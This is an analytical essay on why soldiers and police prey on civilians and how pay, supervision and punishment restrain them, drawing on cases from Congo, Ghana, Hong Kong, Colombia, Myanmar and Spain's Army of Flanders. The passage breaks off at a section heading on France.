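# The cost of restraining predatory soldiers and police, compared with the cost of automated enforcers

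## Why soldiers and police rob the people they control

Governments arm soldiers and police to defend territory and keep order. Some soldiers and officers use their weapons and authority to take things for themselves. They loot houses, charge drivers to pass checkpoints, or demand money or sex from people who cannot safely refuse.

An enforcer is a soldier, police officer or guard who uses or threatens force on a ruler's behalf. The ruler is whoever heads the chain of command, whether a president, a junta, a rebel leader or an elected cabinet. Predation is looting, extortion or violence that enforcers commit for their own gain, without orders from the ruler. Ordered violence is harm that enforcers do to civilians on instructions from the ruler or the command. Better discipline can reduce predation but not ordered violence, because a disciplined soldier obeys his superiors.

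### A retreat through Minova

In November 2012 the army of the Democratic Republic of Congo lost Goma, a city on the country's eastern border, to the M23, a rebel movement of former soldiers who had mutinied that spring. The defeated units retreated about 50 kilometres to Minova, a market town on Lake Kivu. The UN Joint Human Rights Office's *Human Rights Violations Perpetrated by Soldiers of the Congolese Armed Forces* (2013) put their number at 6,000 to 8,000, with their families accompanying them. The state paid these soldiers little and irregularly. They arrived drunk and hungry, and their commanders had disappeared, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Congo* (2013).

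Soldiers went into houses, usually in groups of three to six, threatened the people inside and took what they could find. One or two carried off the goods and another stood guard while the rest raped women and girls. The UN office documented 135 cases of rape or attempted rape over ten days, along with systematic looting in Minova and the villages around it. At two camps for displaced people, soldiers waited for aid workers to hand out supplies, then took them from the recipients the following evening.

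Human Rights Watch's *Justice on Trial* (2015), which draws on more than 65 interviews and the court documents, reports no evidence that soldiers were ordered or encouraged to rape and pillage. It faults the commanders for failing to control their troops. One army sergeant told a journalist that his commanding officer had ordered him to rape. Another soldier said that 25 men had agreed to it among themselves, and that he did it for pleasure, not out of anger. The sergeant had an obvious motive to blame a superior, so most of these men probably acted for themselves, though one unit may have been given an order. A private appetite is something an enforcer personally wants and can get through predation, such as money, goods, sex or revenge.

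The army had sent two of the battalions to Minova to hold the area in case the M23 attacked, and investigators later singled out those two as chief suspects. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) needs another (the agent) to act in his interest but cannot fully see what the agent does. The ruler wanted the town defended, but many of the soldiers wanted goats, cash and women. He was in the capital, on the other side of the country, and could not see what they did in people's houses.

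### Why the ruler sees so little

A patrol works out of its superiors' sight, often at night. The only witnesses are its victims, whom it can threaten, and its own members, who share the proceeds. Any report of a robbery reaches the ruler through officers who can expect to be blamed for it. The ruler may learn that soldiers looted a town but not which ones.

Minova shows how hard it can be to establish which soldiers committed the crimes. The soldiers were new to the area and had become separated from their regular units, and the army had replaced commanders just before the retreat. When a prosecutor arrived from the capital five months later, he asked battalion commanders to name the culprits. Two of them handed over lists of men who had missed roll call, and those men, with their company and battalion commanders, made up most of the defendants at the trial. Missing roll call during a rout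 is weak evidence of looting. Accounts conflict even on the best-documented killing, in which a soldier shot a 14-year-old boy who was resisting the theft of a goat. The UN office placed the killer in the 391st Battalion, while Human Rights Watch names a corporal of the 1008th, a unit from a different military region. None of the commanders on trial had authority over the corporal.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in early 2025, when the M23 advanced again with Rwandan support. The Citizen's *Congo army desertion trials cast spotlight on a broken force* (2025) describes rapid trials of more than 300 soldiers on charges that included rape, murder, pillage and extortion. The soldiers earned around $100 a month, and the military command had left by boat the night before Goma fell without telling the troops. Most of the accused said that some soldiers had robbed civilians but denied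 doing so themselves. "We were looking for our unit," one said. Some were surely lying, and the courts had little means of telling which. After further defeats that December, a committee of Congo's parliament criticised the army's weak cohesion and fragile chain of command, ADF Magazine reports.

Restraint means what a ruler does to limit predation, mainly through pay, supervision and punishment. Pay gives the enforcer an income that he would lose if dismissed, and how large it has to be depends on what he can steal and how likely he is to get caught. Supervision, along with training, raises the chance that someone who can act on the abuse finds out. Punishment, from dismissal to execution, makes getting caught worse. All three depend on the officers in between, who have to pass on the wages, watch the men and report what they see, but who may also want to enrich themselves.

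### Three abuses that look the same to the victim

When soldiers or police rob a shopkeeper, he cannot know who will end up with his stock. A ruler deciding what to do mainly needs to find out who does.

Some soldiers steal only for themselves and their families. *DR Congo soldiers sentenced to death for fleeing battle*, in The Eastleigh Voice, reports that the army in eastern Congo detained 27 men who had abandoned their positions and, according to its spokesman, were stealing from shops in a nearby village. The army also detained four of their wives, who had received the goods. Restraint is most likely to work on soldiers like these, who might have stayed honest if they had earned a decent wage or feared an officer who was watching.

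In other cases a commander collects through his men. He decides where the checkpoint stands or how much each officer must bring in, and takes a share, as traffic police commanders in Kinshasa have done. His subordinates are following orders, but the orders are not the ruler's, so this is still predation. It can be hard to identify from outside. Transparency International's *Abuse of civilian populations* cites a finding that about 59% of police checkpoints in Afghanistan were collecting illegal tolls, which is hard to explain if officers were acting without their superiors' knowledge. In Khampat, a town in Myanmar, residents described soldiers breaking into almost every house and shop and loading the contents onto 12-wheel trucks, according to Burma News International's *Junta troops loot civilians' belongings in Khampat*. The trucks suggest that someone more senior was involved, since a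 private does not normally control a fleet of them. Neither source shows how far up the money or goods went.

Raising the wages of the lower ranks does much less to prevent robbery when their commander demands a cut, because he can take it from well-paid men as easily as from poor ones. Supervision does not help while he is the supervisor, so the ruler has to watch and punish the commander, using information that does not come through him.

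The third possibility is that the ruler wants the harm done. Emptying a district of its people deprives an insurgency of food, shelter and information. Azam and Hoeffler's *Violence Against Civilians in Civil Wars* (2002) uses data on African refugees to compare this motive with looting to make up for missing funds. If soldiers attack civilians because the army is short of money, more money should mean fewer refugees. Azam and Hoeffler found that more foreign aid went with more refugees, after controlling for war, and concluded that the violence served military ends. Refugee numbers are a crude measure of violence, and an average across many wars cannot show the motive in any one of them. Still, the result is a warning about pay as a remedy, because money that might keep a hungry unit from looting will fund more attacks on civilians if the ruler wants terror.

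Actual cases often mix these motives. Human Rights Watch's *South Sudan* (2026) reports that government forces and allied fighters executed at least eight civilians, raped women, and burned and pillaged property during fighting in Nagero County in 2025. The forces accused some of their victims of supporting the opposition, which suggests a military purpose, while pillage usually suggests a private one. Human Rights Watch wants the government to suspend commanders credibly implicated in abuses and hold the forces' leaders to account. If the leadership approved of the campaign, punishing a few looters would not address most of the harm.

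Colombia's "false positives" do not fit neatly into any of the three descriptions. Soldiers murdered civilians, or hired criminals to do it, and presented the bodies as guerrillas killed in combat. They did so for private gain, but the gain came from the state, which was pressing the army for results and rewarded high body counts with promotions, cash and trips abroad. The state paid and supervised its soldiers, but it tied both pay and supervision to body counts, so more of either on the same terms would have made things worse.

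### What predation costs a ruler

Predation reduces a ruler's tax revenue. People who expect soldiers to take the harvest plant less or leave, which leaves the ruler less to tax. In *On Thugs and Heroes* (2004), the economist Jean-Paul Azam adds that looting makes farming less worthwhile, so joining an armed group and looting others becomes more attractive. The ruler loses taxpayers, and some of them may join the ruler's enemies.

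Civilians also stop helping an army that abuses them. An army fighting rebels depends on residents to tell it who is moving where, and Transparency International notes that abuse interrupts this flow of information. In 2025, a Congolese army spokesman warned that the accused soldiers' "atrocities" might push the population to aid the rebel advance.

Predation also weakens an army as a fighting force, because soldiers carrying stolen goods from village to village in groups of five are not holding a front line. At Minova the rout came before the looting, so predation did not scatter those units, though it probably made them harder to reassemble. In 2025 allied militias in the Congolese city of Uvira tried to disarm fleeing soldiers, and the clashes killed 30 people, according to one humanitarian source. An army that robs civilians can also lose foreign support. UN peacekeepers flew 18 attack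 helicopter missions for the Congolese army in the days before Goma fell. In February 2013 they started proceedings to cut off support to the two battalions under most suspicion over Minova, and halted the proceedings only after the army suspended those battalions' commanders and deputies.

### When it costs him little

Some rulers put up with all this because predation also saves them money. A soldier who can loot will serve for lower wages, or for none. Azam adds a less obvious saving, which is that robbing farmers makes soldiers cheaper to hire. Suppose a man can grow one unit of output a year, and soldiers raid each farm with probability $q$ and take a share $\delta$ of the crop. He will join the army for any wage that matches what he expects to keep as a farmer:

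$$w = 1 - q\delta$$

If soldiers raid every farm and take 80% of the crop, the wage a ruler must offer both fighters and raiders falls from 1 to 0.2. But raiders do not farm. Azam assumes one raider for each farm hit, so raiding every farm means that half of the men who are not fighting produce nothing. Each additional raid makes the next one cheaper to staff, so the ruler's best choice is always either no raiding or raiding everywhere.

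Which extreme he chooses depends on how selfish he is. Let $\theta$ run from 0, for a ruler who counts each subject's welfare equally with his own, to 1, for a ruler who cares only about himself, and let $f$ be the share of the population that he would put into combat if he chose raiding. Raiding everywhere pays when

$$\theta > \frac{1 - f}{2\delta}$$

With a fifth of the people fighting and raids taking 80% of the crop, the threshold is 0.5, so a fairly selfish ruler will raid. If raids take only 40%, the threshold rises to 1 and even a wholly selfish ruler leaves the farmers alone. Aid that compensates raided farmers also discourages raiding, because it keeps up the wage soldiers can demand. Azam did not allow for soldiers stealing the aid itself, as they did around Minova. The model is untested, and it assumes the ruler has perfect control over who raids and who fights, so strictly it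 describes raiding as a policy. A ruler who simply lets his soldiers live off the population saves some of the same money without ordering raids.

Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Congo, then called Zaire, until 1997, may have been such a ruler. Thousands of his soldiers in the cities went unpaid. A Western missionary who had worked in the country since the 1960s told The Independent that Mobutu was encouraging the resulting terror to punish a public that had turned against him. This is one man's allegation, but Mobutu stayed in power after soldiers looted the capital in 1991 and again in 1993. He also had copper wealth, so he lost less from the ruin of shopkeepers and farmers than a ruler who lived off their taxes would have.

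The greater harm to Mobutu came when he needed the army to fight. As rebels approached the capital in 1997, *Army 'Defending' Zaire's Capital More Ready to Run Than Fight*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that a political source close to him said he could count on no one in the military. *The Collapse of Zaire* describes how the unpaid army collapsed quickly, while the population either supported the rebels or did not oppose them. A ruler with no serious armed rival may think this danger is remote enough to ignore.

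Rulers who do want to stop predation need to know whether better pay, closer supervision and harsher punishment reduce looting and extortion, what these measures cost, and how much they weaken the loyalty of the armed men on whom the rulers depend. They also need to know whether machines would be cheaper. An automated enforcer is a machine that does part of an enforcer's work, such as patrol, surveillance or the use of force, with few or no people directing each act. Its appeal is that it gains nothing from theft, though the people who direct, program, maintain and buy it might.

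## How higher pay can deter theft and extortion

Rulers have disagreed for centuries about whether raising pay restrains officials. In the 1070s Wang Anshi, the chief minister of China, raised officials' salaries to stop them embezzling state funds. In 1868 the governor of Hong Kong opposed a pay rise for his police because he thought it would probably only bring "the acceptance of bribes in addition to increased salaries". Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025), in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?*, recount both episodes before testing the idea on Hong Kong's corruption records. Either man could have been right, because higher pay deters an officer from stealing only if he thinks he might lose his job for it.

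### The wage that keeps an officer honest

The standard argument comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. Suppose a police officer earns a wage of $w$ a month, could earn $v$ in another job, and can make an extra $b$ a month by extorting money from drivers. The detection probability, $p$, is the chance that someone discovers the abuse and punishes it. If caught, the officer loses his job and the money he took, and earns $v$ elsewhere.

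An honest officer gets $w$ for certain. A dishonest one gets $v$ with probability $p$, and $w + b$ the rest of the time. Honesty is at least as good as long as

$$w \ge pv + (1-p)(w+b)$$

Subtracting $(1-p)w$ from both sides and dividing by $p$ gives the lowest wage that keeps him honest:

$$w \ge v + b\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The gap between $w$ and $v$ is the wage premium, meaning pay above what the enforcer could earn elsewhere, which he loses on dismissal.

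Suppose the officer could earn $100 a month elsewhere and can extort $50 a month in his post. If his superiors catch abuse one time in ten, the ruler has to pay him $550 a month to deter it. He gets away with it nine times for each time he is caught, so the extra pay he loses when caught has to match nine gains of $50. If they catch half of all abuse, the extra pay has to match only one gain, and $150 is enough.

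Pay and detection therefore substitute for each other. A ruler who raises the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.5 can cut the wage by $400 a month without tempting the officer to steal or extort. This saves money if the added supervision costs less than $400 a month per officer.

Raising an officer's pay does not deter him from stealing if he has no chance of being caught, because he keeps his salary either way.

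The formula treats the job as lasting a single month, which makes honesty look more expensive than it usually is. Suppose the officer expects to hold his post for $N$ months if he behaves, counting the present one. Dismissal then costs him $N$ months of premium instead of one. If he values later pay as much as pay now, the condition becomes

$$w \ge v + \frac{b}{N}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With the same outside wage and the same takings, the monthly wage that keeps him honest is:

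| Detection probability | Job lasts one month | Job expected to last ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $5,050 | $595 |
| 0.05 | $1,050 | $195 |
| 0.1 | $550 | $145 |
| 0.25 | $250 | $115 |
| 0.5 | $150 | $105 |

The deterrent effect of higher pay probably depends a great deal on how long a soldier expects to be paid. A clerk in a stable government can count on decades of salary, so if he is fired for stealing, even a small pay premium adds up to a large loss. A soldier whose army is falling apart may not expect next month's wage, so the same salary hardly deters him. The Congolese troops who looted Minova were in roughly that position. The threat of dismissal is weaker still when wages arrive late or officers steal them.

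Punishment beyond dismissal reduces the wage the ruler has to pay. An officer who expects prison if caught compares his wage with zero instead of the $100 he could earn after dismissal. At a detection probability of 0.1, the wage that deters him falls from $550 to $450. Becker and Stigler also pointed out that a ruler could recoup the cost of high wages by charging recruits an entrance fee, since they would be willing to pay for a job with higher wages than they could earn elsewhere. But few recruits to a poor country's police could pay several months' wages in advance, and a man who borrowed to buy his post would start work needing extra money.

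The model also assumes that an officer cares only about his average expected income. An officer who dislikes risk would accept a smaller premium, because honest income is safer. The premium needed to deter abuses with other motives is harder to estimate. A soldier may value revenge or sex far more than anything he could steal, so a wage that stops him from stealing goats may not stop him from committing rape.

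### Ghana doubles its police pay

Ghana's police were historically its worst-paid public workers. In July 2010 the government moved them onto a new pay scale that doubled their salaries, partly in the hope of ending roadside bribery. Customs officers, who stop trucks on the same roads, did not get a similar raise.

*Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, by Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, tests whether higher pay reduces extortion, using records from truck drivers on the road of nearly 1,000 kilometres between Tema, a port in Ghana, and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. A project of the US aid agency gave drivers a form to record every stop, the type of official who stopped them, how long it took and how much they paid. The records cover over 2,100 trips and about 45,000 stops between 2006 and 2012. Only drivers whose papers were in order took part, so these payments were very unlikely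 to be lawful fines.

Bribes might have changed after 2010 for reasons unrelated to police pay, such as a busier road. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang therefore subtracted the change in bribes among customs officers from the change among police over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. They then added data on stops by police, customs officers and gendarmes in Burkina Faso, whose pay had not changed, and compared payments by the same truck on the same trip in both countries.

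Ghana's police spent 19% longer at each stop arguing for money, an extra 1.6 minutes, relative to customs officers. The average payment per stop rose by 25 to 28%, or about a quarter of a dollar. When the comparison includes Burkina Faso, the estimated rise in payments is about a third.

The share of stops where police let a driver through without a bribe also rose, from 10% to 19%. The average payment still went up, even with those stops counted as zero. But police stopped each truck about 8% more often, so the number of bribes a driver paid per trip did not fall.

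Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang explain this with reference income, the income a person feels he ought to have. People dislike falling short of it more than they like exceeding it, so an officer works harder for bribes while he is below it. If doubling his salary raises his reference income by more than the salary itself, he ends up further below it than before. They credit the idea to an Accra taxi driver named Kofi, who told them that the pay rise had made policemen "more important" and that important people needed more money.

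The data fit this account but do not establish it, since nobody measured what officers thought they deserved. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang also considered that relatives may have demanded more from better-paid officers, or that officers may have hoped to win promotion by collecting more. They thought both explanations less likely, partly because the promotions promised under the reform did not seem to have happened.

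The evidence for larger bribes is weaker than the evidence for longer stops. Police bribes were already rising relative to customs bribes between 2008 and the reform, so some of the later increase may be a continuation of that trend. The trend is absent in the final year before the reform, and a test that pretends the reform happened in July 2009 finds no effect, which is reassuring. Customs officers also started taking smaller bribes after July 2010, and if something other than the reform caused that, the method would count it as a rise in police bribes. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang point out that even if the old trend had continued, doubling pay would still have failed to reduce bribes. That conclusion is fairly safe, but it is less safe to say that the raise made bribery worse.

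Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang's study has not had the scrutiny of journal publication. The International Growth Centre, which funds research on developing economies, lists it as a February 2016 working paper, and Bris and colleagues still cited it as unpublished in June 2025.

The Becker-Stigler formula makes the lack of improvement less surprising. Suppose an officer earns $150 a month, could earn $100 elsewhere, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. In the one-month version, he will turn down any month's takings below about $6. Doubling his pay to $300 raises that threshold to about $22, so he will still take the money if he can make $50 a month on the road. Ghana did not step up enforcement of its anti-corruption laws when it raised pay, so police had little new reason to worry about losing their jobs.

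### Hong Kong and the chance of getting caught

In 1973 Peter Godber, a deputy district police commander in Hong Kong, was under investigation and about to face arrest when he used his police pass to get around immigration controls and fled to London. Investigators found he had bank deposits worth five times his total earnings from 20 years of service. Corruption had spread through most of the government by then, and the police were responsible for investigating it. The public outcry led the governor to create the Independent Commission Against Corruption in February 1974, outside the civil service and answerable directly to him.

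The commission could use a law, in force since 1971, that made it an offence for an official to hold wealth out of proportion to his pay and required the accused to explain where the money came from. Prosecutors could therefore win convictions without a witness to any particular bribe, which is useful when victims are afraid to talk. Courts usually sent the guilty to prison. Before 1974, two-thirds of complaints were anonymous because people feared retaliation. By 1980, less than one-third were.

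Bris and colleagues used the commission's records from 1974 to 2019, which cover 90 government departments and include 41,540 complaints from the public, 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions. All the departments faced the same laws, courts and investigators, so the researchers could compare better-paid departments with worse-paid ones in the same year. Some jobs offer more chances to take bribes, so the researchers also adjusted for how often the commission had reviewed each department's procedures.

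A 10% rise in a department's average salary was associated with a 10 to 18% fall in convictions about three years later, the usual time between the start of an offence and a court case. Prosecutions fell by 2%, and the total value of bribes fell by 4 to 5%.

The results are in the direction Becker and Stigler would expect, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Departments averaged only about one conviction every three years, so percentage changes in convictions vary widely. If better pay had made officials more honest by 10% or more, prosecutions should have fallen by about as much as convictions, but they fell by far less. Individual bribes were also smaller in better-paid departments. The version of the model that Bris and colleagues use predicts larger bribes, because an official with more to lose should want more money for taking the risk.

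The measure of pay is also a problem. It divides each department's wage bill by its number of staff, so the average also rises when a department hires more senior people or loses junior ones. Hong Kong adjusts civil service pay across the whole government, with modest differences between bands, so much of the variation between departments probably comes from who worked there. Senior or better-educated staff might take fewer bribes for reasons other than pay. Comparing each department with its own past removes only the differences between departments that stay fixed over time.

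The police account for 45% of the convictions and are the department most relevant to predation. Among police alone, higher pay still went with less corruption, but the sample was small and the result depended on which other factors Bris and colleagues controlled for. The study is therefore better evidence about civil servants than about armed men.

Bris and colleagues repeated their analysis of Hong Kong on successive 15-year periods. In most periods, better-paid departments had less corruption. But in many of the periods between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, around Hong Kong's return to China in 1997, better-paid departments had more corruption.

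Enforcement itself had not weakened. The laws stayed the same, and the commission's investigators grew from about 4 per 1,000 civil servants in 1993 to 6 by 2002. But the share of the public who thought the commission effective fell by almost 20 percentage points between 1993 and 2000, and had recovered by 2010. Bris and colleagues conclude that pay stopped deterring officials when they doubted they would be caught. If this is right, the detection probability in the formula is the officer's own estimate, and rumour alone can deprive a ruler of the benefit of high wages.

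Another possible explanation is that officials expected to leave their jobs soon. Before 1997, many people feared that officials would take what they could and leave the territory. An official who plans to emigrate next year has little future salary to lose, even if he thinks he will probably be caught. Both explanations are consistent with the formula, and we cannot tell them apart using a single political transition. Bris and colleagues checked whether pay freezes could explain the reversal, but the timing did not fit.

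### How much of the difference enforcement explains

Weak enforcement can explain why Ghana's pay rise failed to reduce bribes, but it cannot by itself explain an increase. An officer who faces no chance of detection should behave the same at any salary, so if Ghana's police did take more, another factor, such as rising expectations, also contributed.

Bris and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Sheetal Chand and Karl Moene of Ghana's tax collection agencies, where corruption fell after the government raised salaries and tightened enforcement. The study describes one reform without a formal test, and because the two changes were made together, it is unclear how much higher pay contributed. The result still makes it less likely that Ghanaian officials simply do not respond to incentives.

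Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied wages and auditing together during a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires in 1996 and 1997, using the prices that hospitals paid for supplies as a sign of graft. According to Bris and colleagues' review, higher wages went with less corruption in some circumstances and made no difference in others. This fits the formula, in which pay matters most when auditing is neither very weak nor very strict. No affordable wage deters theft if auditors catch almost nobody, and an ordinary wage is enough if they catch almost everybody. Bris and colleagues are cautious about the price measure because officials who know they are being watched may follow purchasing rules more closely, even if they were not taking bribes before.

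Experiments mostly suggest that higher pay reduces corruption. In Burkina Faso, Olivier Armantier and Amadou Boly hired people to mark exam papers, and the better-paid markers were less likely to accept a bribe. Bris and colleagues list two laboratory experiments with similar results and two that found no effect. In all of these experiments, the experimenter controlled the rules, which a ruler cannot do with soldiers in a distant province.

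The Ghana and Hong Kong studies also differ in ways unrelated to enforcement. The Ghana study follows a sudden doubling of pay, while the Hong Kong study uses much smaller pay differences between departments. Drivers recorded every payment in Ghana, but Hong Kong's figures include only offences that came to light. Neither study could compare a pay rise alone with the same rise plus closer supervision in the same force. Enforcement is still the most likely reason for the different results, because the theory predicts it and Hong Kong's results weakened when confidence in enforcement fell. This is little evidence for a ruler deciding whether to double an army's pay.

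### Paying soldiers for bodies

Besides paying a salary that an officer keeps unless he is caught stealing, a government can pay for results. Becker and Stigler advocated privatising law enforcement, which would make profit the enforcer's motive. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply to their article, argues that private enforcers are clearly preferable in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed. Payment by results can go very badly when enforcers report the results themselves, as happened in Colombia.

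The "false positives", civilians whom soldiers murdered and counted as guerrillas, became far more common under Álvaro Uribe. He won Colombia's presidency in 2002 on a promise to get tough on the rebels, according to the American Economic Association's *Deadly incentives* (2020), and the army rewarded kills between 2003 and 2008. The UN human rights office estimated that soldiers may have murdered as many as 5,000 civilians in this period.

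*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) explains the murders with a model in which a unit can produce a body either by fighting guerrillas, which is dangerous and slow, or by killing a civilian and faking the evidence. A reward for bodies makes both more attractive. Courts discourage only the faked kills, because only those involve a crime that an investigation can expose. Rewards should therefore lead to many more murders where courts are weak.

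They tested this with data on Colombian municipalities from 2000 to 2010, collected by a Jesuit research organisation that recorded killings from local reports, clergy and newspapers. Murders of civilians rose more where local courts were weak and where colonels commanded a larger share of the army's brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is difficult in the Colombian army, so colonels had more to gain from a high body count than generals did.

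The army did not get better security in return. Killings of real guerrillas declined during the reward period, partly because the guerrillas had withdrawn to more remote areas. In municipalities with more colonels, attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not noticeably fall, and local courts got worse. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that officers with enough power may deliberately weaken the courts to protect what they earn from fake kills. In the formula's terms, armed men who gain enough from abuse may be able to lower the detection probability themselves.

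Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons do not prove that the rewards caused the murders, since something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. But before the rewards began, murders in these municipalities followed the same trend as elsewhere, and the difference disappeared after 2008, when the press exposed the killings. The exposure probably made punishment more likely, and it also helped end the rewards, so the decline does not show which mattered more.

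In Becker and Stigler's model, a reward for a faked kill has the same effect as loot. If the state pays $50 for a body, the officer's gain from abuse rises by $50. At a detection probability of 0.1, the state would have to raise his monthly wage by $450 to offset the added temptation.

Acemoglu and colleagues quote a Philippine police officer who told Amnesty International that headquarters secretly paid his unit between 8,000 and 15,000 pesos ($161 to $302) for each person killed in an anti-drug operation, and nothing for an arrest. They also note that payment by results has generally improved public servants' work in developing countries when someone else monitors them, but that it backfired among nurses in India, who were largely unmonitored. A ruler who wants to reward soldiers for results therefore needs a count that does not come from the soldiers, which requires much the same supervision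 as a fixed salary does.

### When the loot becomes more valuable

If soldiers attack civilians for gain, they should attack more when there is more to take, and the wage needed to deter them should rise too. With a detection probability of 0.1 and outside pay of $100, a rise in monthly takings from $50 to $75 lifts the necessary wage from $550 to $775. Pay set just high enough to deter abuse in ordinary years will be too low when crops are worth more.

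Davis, Lopez-Pena and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Drivers of State Violence against Civilians*, tested this in Myanmar, where rice is the main crop. They compared violence in the townships with the best land for rice to violence elsewhere as rice prices rose and fell. Their fuller draft, *Causes and Consequences of State Violence against Civilians* (2023), combines international prices with soil and climate data for the country's 330 townships between 2010 and 2020. When rice was expensive, state forces attacked ethnic minority civilians more in good rice townships, and also looted and destroyed more property there.

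Rising crop prices usually calm a civil war because labourers would rather farm than fight, as Davis, López-Peña and colleagues (2026) explain in *When rising food prices fuel state violence*. This happens when both sides recruit from the same farm workers. But in Myanmar the army was far stronger than the people it attacked, so higher rice prices mainly made the victims more worth robbing.

The price data cannot show who gained from the seizures. Soldiers might have looted for themselves, since the rice they could seize was worth more and their wages bought less food. Commanders might equally have sent them to take it for the state. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing who ended up with the land and the harvest.

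In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country, into Bangladesh. Davis and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of the refugee households and found that about 79% had lost farmland, 60% draft animals, 56% machinery and 34% stored crops. Soldiers may have kept some of the animals and stored rice. The government harvested more than 70,000 acres that the refugees had farmed, a crop worth about $5.3 million, and state media reported that the proceeds went into the national budget. Non-Rohingya civilians settled on some of the land, and the military claimed ownership of it.

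The largest traced gains therefore went to the state, the army as an institution and the new settlers. The government denied that it had targeted the Rohingya and described the violence as a response to militant attacks. If the leadership did want the land, the expulsion was closer to violence ordered from above than to predation by soldiers, and raising soldiers' wages would have done little to protect the Rohingya. Higher pay makes enforcers fear dismissal, but an army that profits from an expulsion has no reason to dismiss the men who carry it out.

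## Getting the pay to the soldier on time

A wage can keep a soldier honest only if he receives it. Many governments pay soldiers less than they promise, or pay them nothing for months. Arrears are wages owed but not paid on time.

A soldier weighs what he can steal against the pay he expects to get, whatever the official pay scale promises. Let $r$ be the share of the promised wage that he thinks will reach him. The condition from the Becker-Stigler model then becomes

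$$w \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(v + \frac{b}{N}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

With the outside wage and takings used earlier, a promised wage of $145 deters a soldier who has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught and expects to serve ten months, provided he fully trusts the promise. If he expects to receive only half the promised wage, the ruler has to promise $290, and if he expects to receive nothing, no promise is large enough.

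Arrears also cause harm that the formula leaves out. A soldier without wages or rations has to eat, and the nearest food usually belongs to civilians. He may also feel entitled to take it as back pay, because he has done his work and the ruler has not paid him.

Officers also lose control of unpaid soldiers. To punish a looter, an officer needs other soldiers to arrest him, and they may side with the looter if they have gone unpaid as long as he has. Punishment becomes rarer, which lowers the detection probability. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the soldier expects to receive only half his pay, the ruler has to promise $390 instead of $145.

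### Mutiny in the Army of Flanders

From the late 1560s Spain kept an army in the Low Countries (roughly today's Belgium and the Netherlands) to put down a revolt. Since Geoffrey Parker's *The Army of Flanders and the Spanish Road* (1972), historians have tended to describe that army's mutinies as strikes over pay. Kattenberg (2016), in *Military Rebellion and Reason of State*, counts at least 45 mutinies between 1572 and 1607. The army had 60,000 to 70,000 men, and the treasury in Madrid could never pay them all at once, so companies competed for whatever money came.

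In December 1599 troops under General Francisco de Mendoza were waiting for orders about winter quarters and running out of food. Around Christmas some of them left without permission, took over the village of Hamont and chose a leader. They pillaged the surrounding area and threatened the town of Mons with "total destruction" unless it paid them a large sum.

Mendoza wanted to attack the mutineers, but he told Archduke Albert, who governed the Low Countries with his wife Isabella, that he had nobody who could do it without causing more trouble. Isabella feared that punishing one man would make the whole camp rebel. So the authorities negotiated, and in March 1600 they moved about 3,000 mutineers into Diest, a small brewing town. Under an arrangement called *sustento*, the town had to support them until their back pay arrived.

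The mutineers had begun by extorting money from towns without permission, and the ruler had now given them this one. An eyewitness estimated that they and their followers numbered about 6,000, or one and a half for every inhabitant. They bought beer free of the tax that normally supplied more than half of the town's income, and some stabled their horses in a tenant's parlour.

That summer a Dutch army advanced into Flanders, and one of Albert's generals had to beg the mutineers for "the tremendous favour" of helping. They agreed and fought at the battle of Nieuwpoort, which the Spanish side lost, then went back to Diest.

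The final settlement cost 518,000 escudos, and the mutineers' upkeep cost another 27,873. Together they came to 16% of what Madrid sent the army in an average year. Most of this was presumably wages the crown already owed, so paying late had only postponed the expense, while adding the upkeep, the losses of Diest and more than a year of doubtful obedience. The king's council advised him to pardon everyone. By then a second group had demanded the same terms as the Diest mutineers and had received the town of Weert. Soldiers who saw this had good reason to think mutiny was the quickest way to get paid.

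The evidence that arrears caused these mutinies is fairly strong. The men asked for their wages and stayed in Diest until the authorities could pay them, and similar mutinies broke out repeatedly. Albert and his officers knew that their failure to pay had weakened their authority. But the army's pay was irregular throughout, so historians have few well-paid years for comparison. Unpaid men extorted money from towns during the mutinies, but it is unclear how much the same men would have taken if Madrid had paid them on time.

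### The sack of Antwerp

The sack of Antwerp, that army's most famous atrocity, is harder to explain by arrears alone. In July 1576 Spanish soldiers who had gone unpaid for years seized the town of Aalst. The Council of State in Brussels, which was governing after the death of the king's governor, outlawed them. In September the local authorities extended the decree to all Spanish troops in the Low Countries and began raising their own army. On 4 November Spanish soldiers attacked Antwerp from its citadel, plundered the city and burned the town hall.

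Contemporaries put the number of dead in the 1576 Spanish Fury at Antwerp at between 7,000 and 18,000. Parker settled on about 8,000, and historians now more often use a figure of about 2,500 civilians, according to *The Origins of the Spanish Fury at Antwerp (1576)* (Fagel, 2020).

Fagel found that the earliest accounts of the sack of Antwerp describe a battle, whereas modern historians outside the city tend to describe a disorderly mutiny. A pamphlet that appeared within days describes some 5,000 men forming up in squadrons outside the citadel, while Walloon and German troops held the barricades against them for hours. The attackers posted musketeers on the street corners, and their young servants set houses on fire only after plundering them. The governor of the city later wrote that his defenders had left their trenches the night before to look for good beds, and had plundered houses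 as well.

The arrears probably helped start the crisis, because without the mutiny at Aalst the authorities might not have outlawed the Spanish troops. But the arrears explain much less of the sack itself. Sancho Dávila, who commanded the citadel, had also been gathering loyal troops there, and armies of the period often sacked cities they had taken by storm, whether or not they had been paid. Antwerp is therefore weak evidence that paying soldiers on time prevents a sack.

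### France replaces the "tax of violence"

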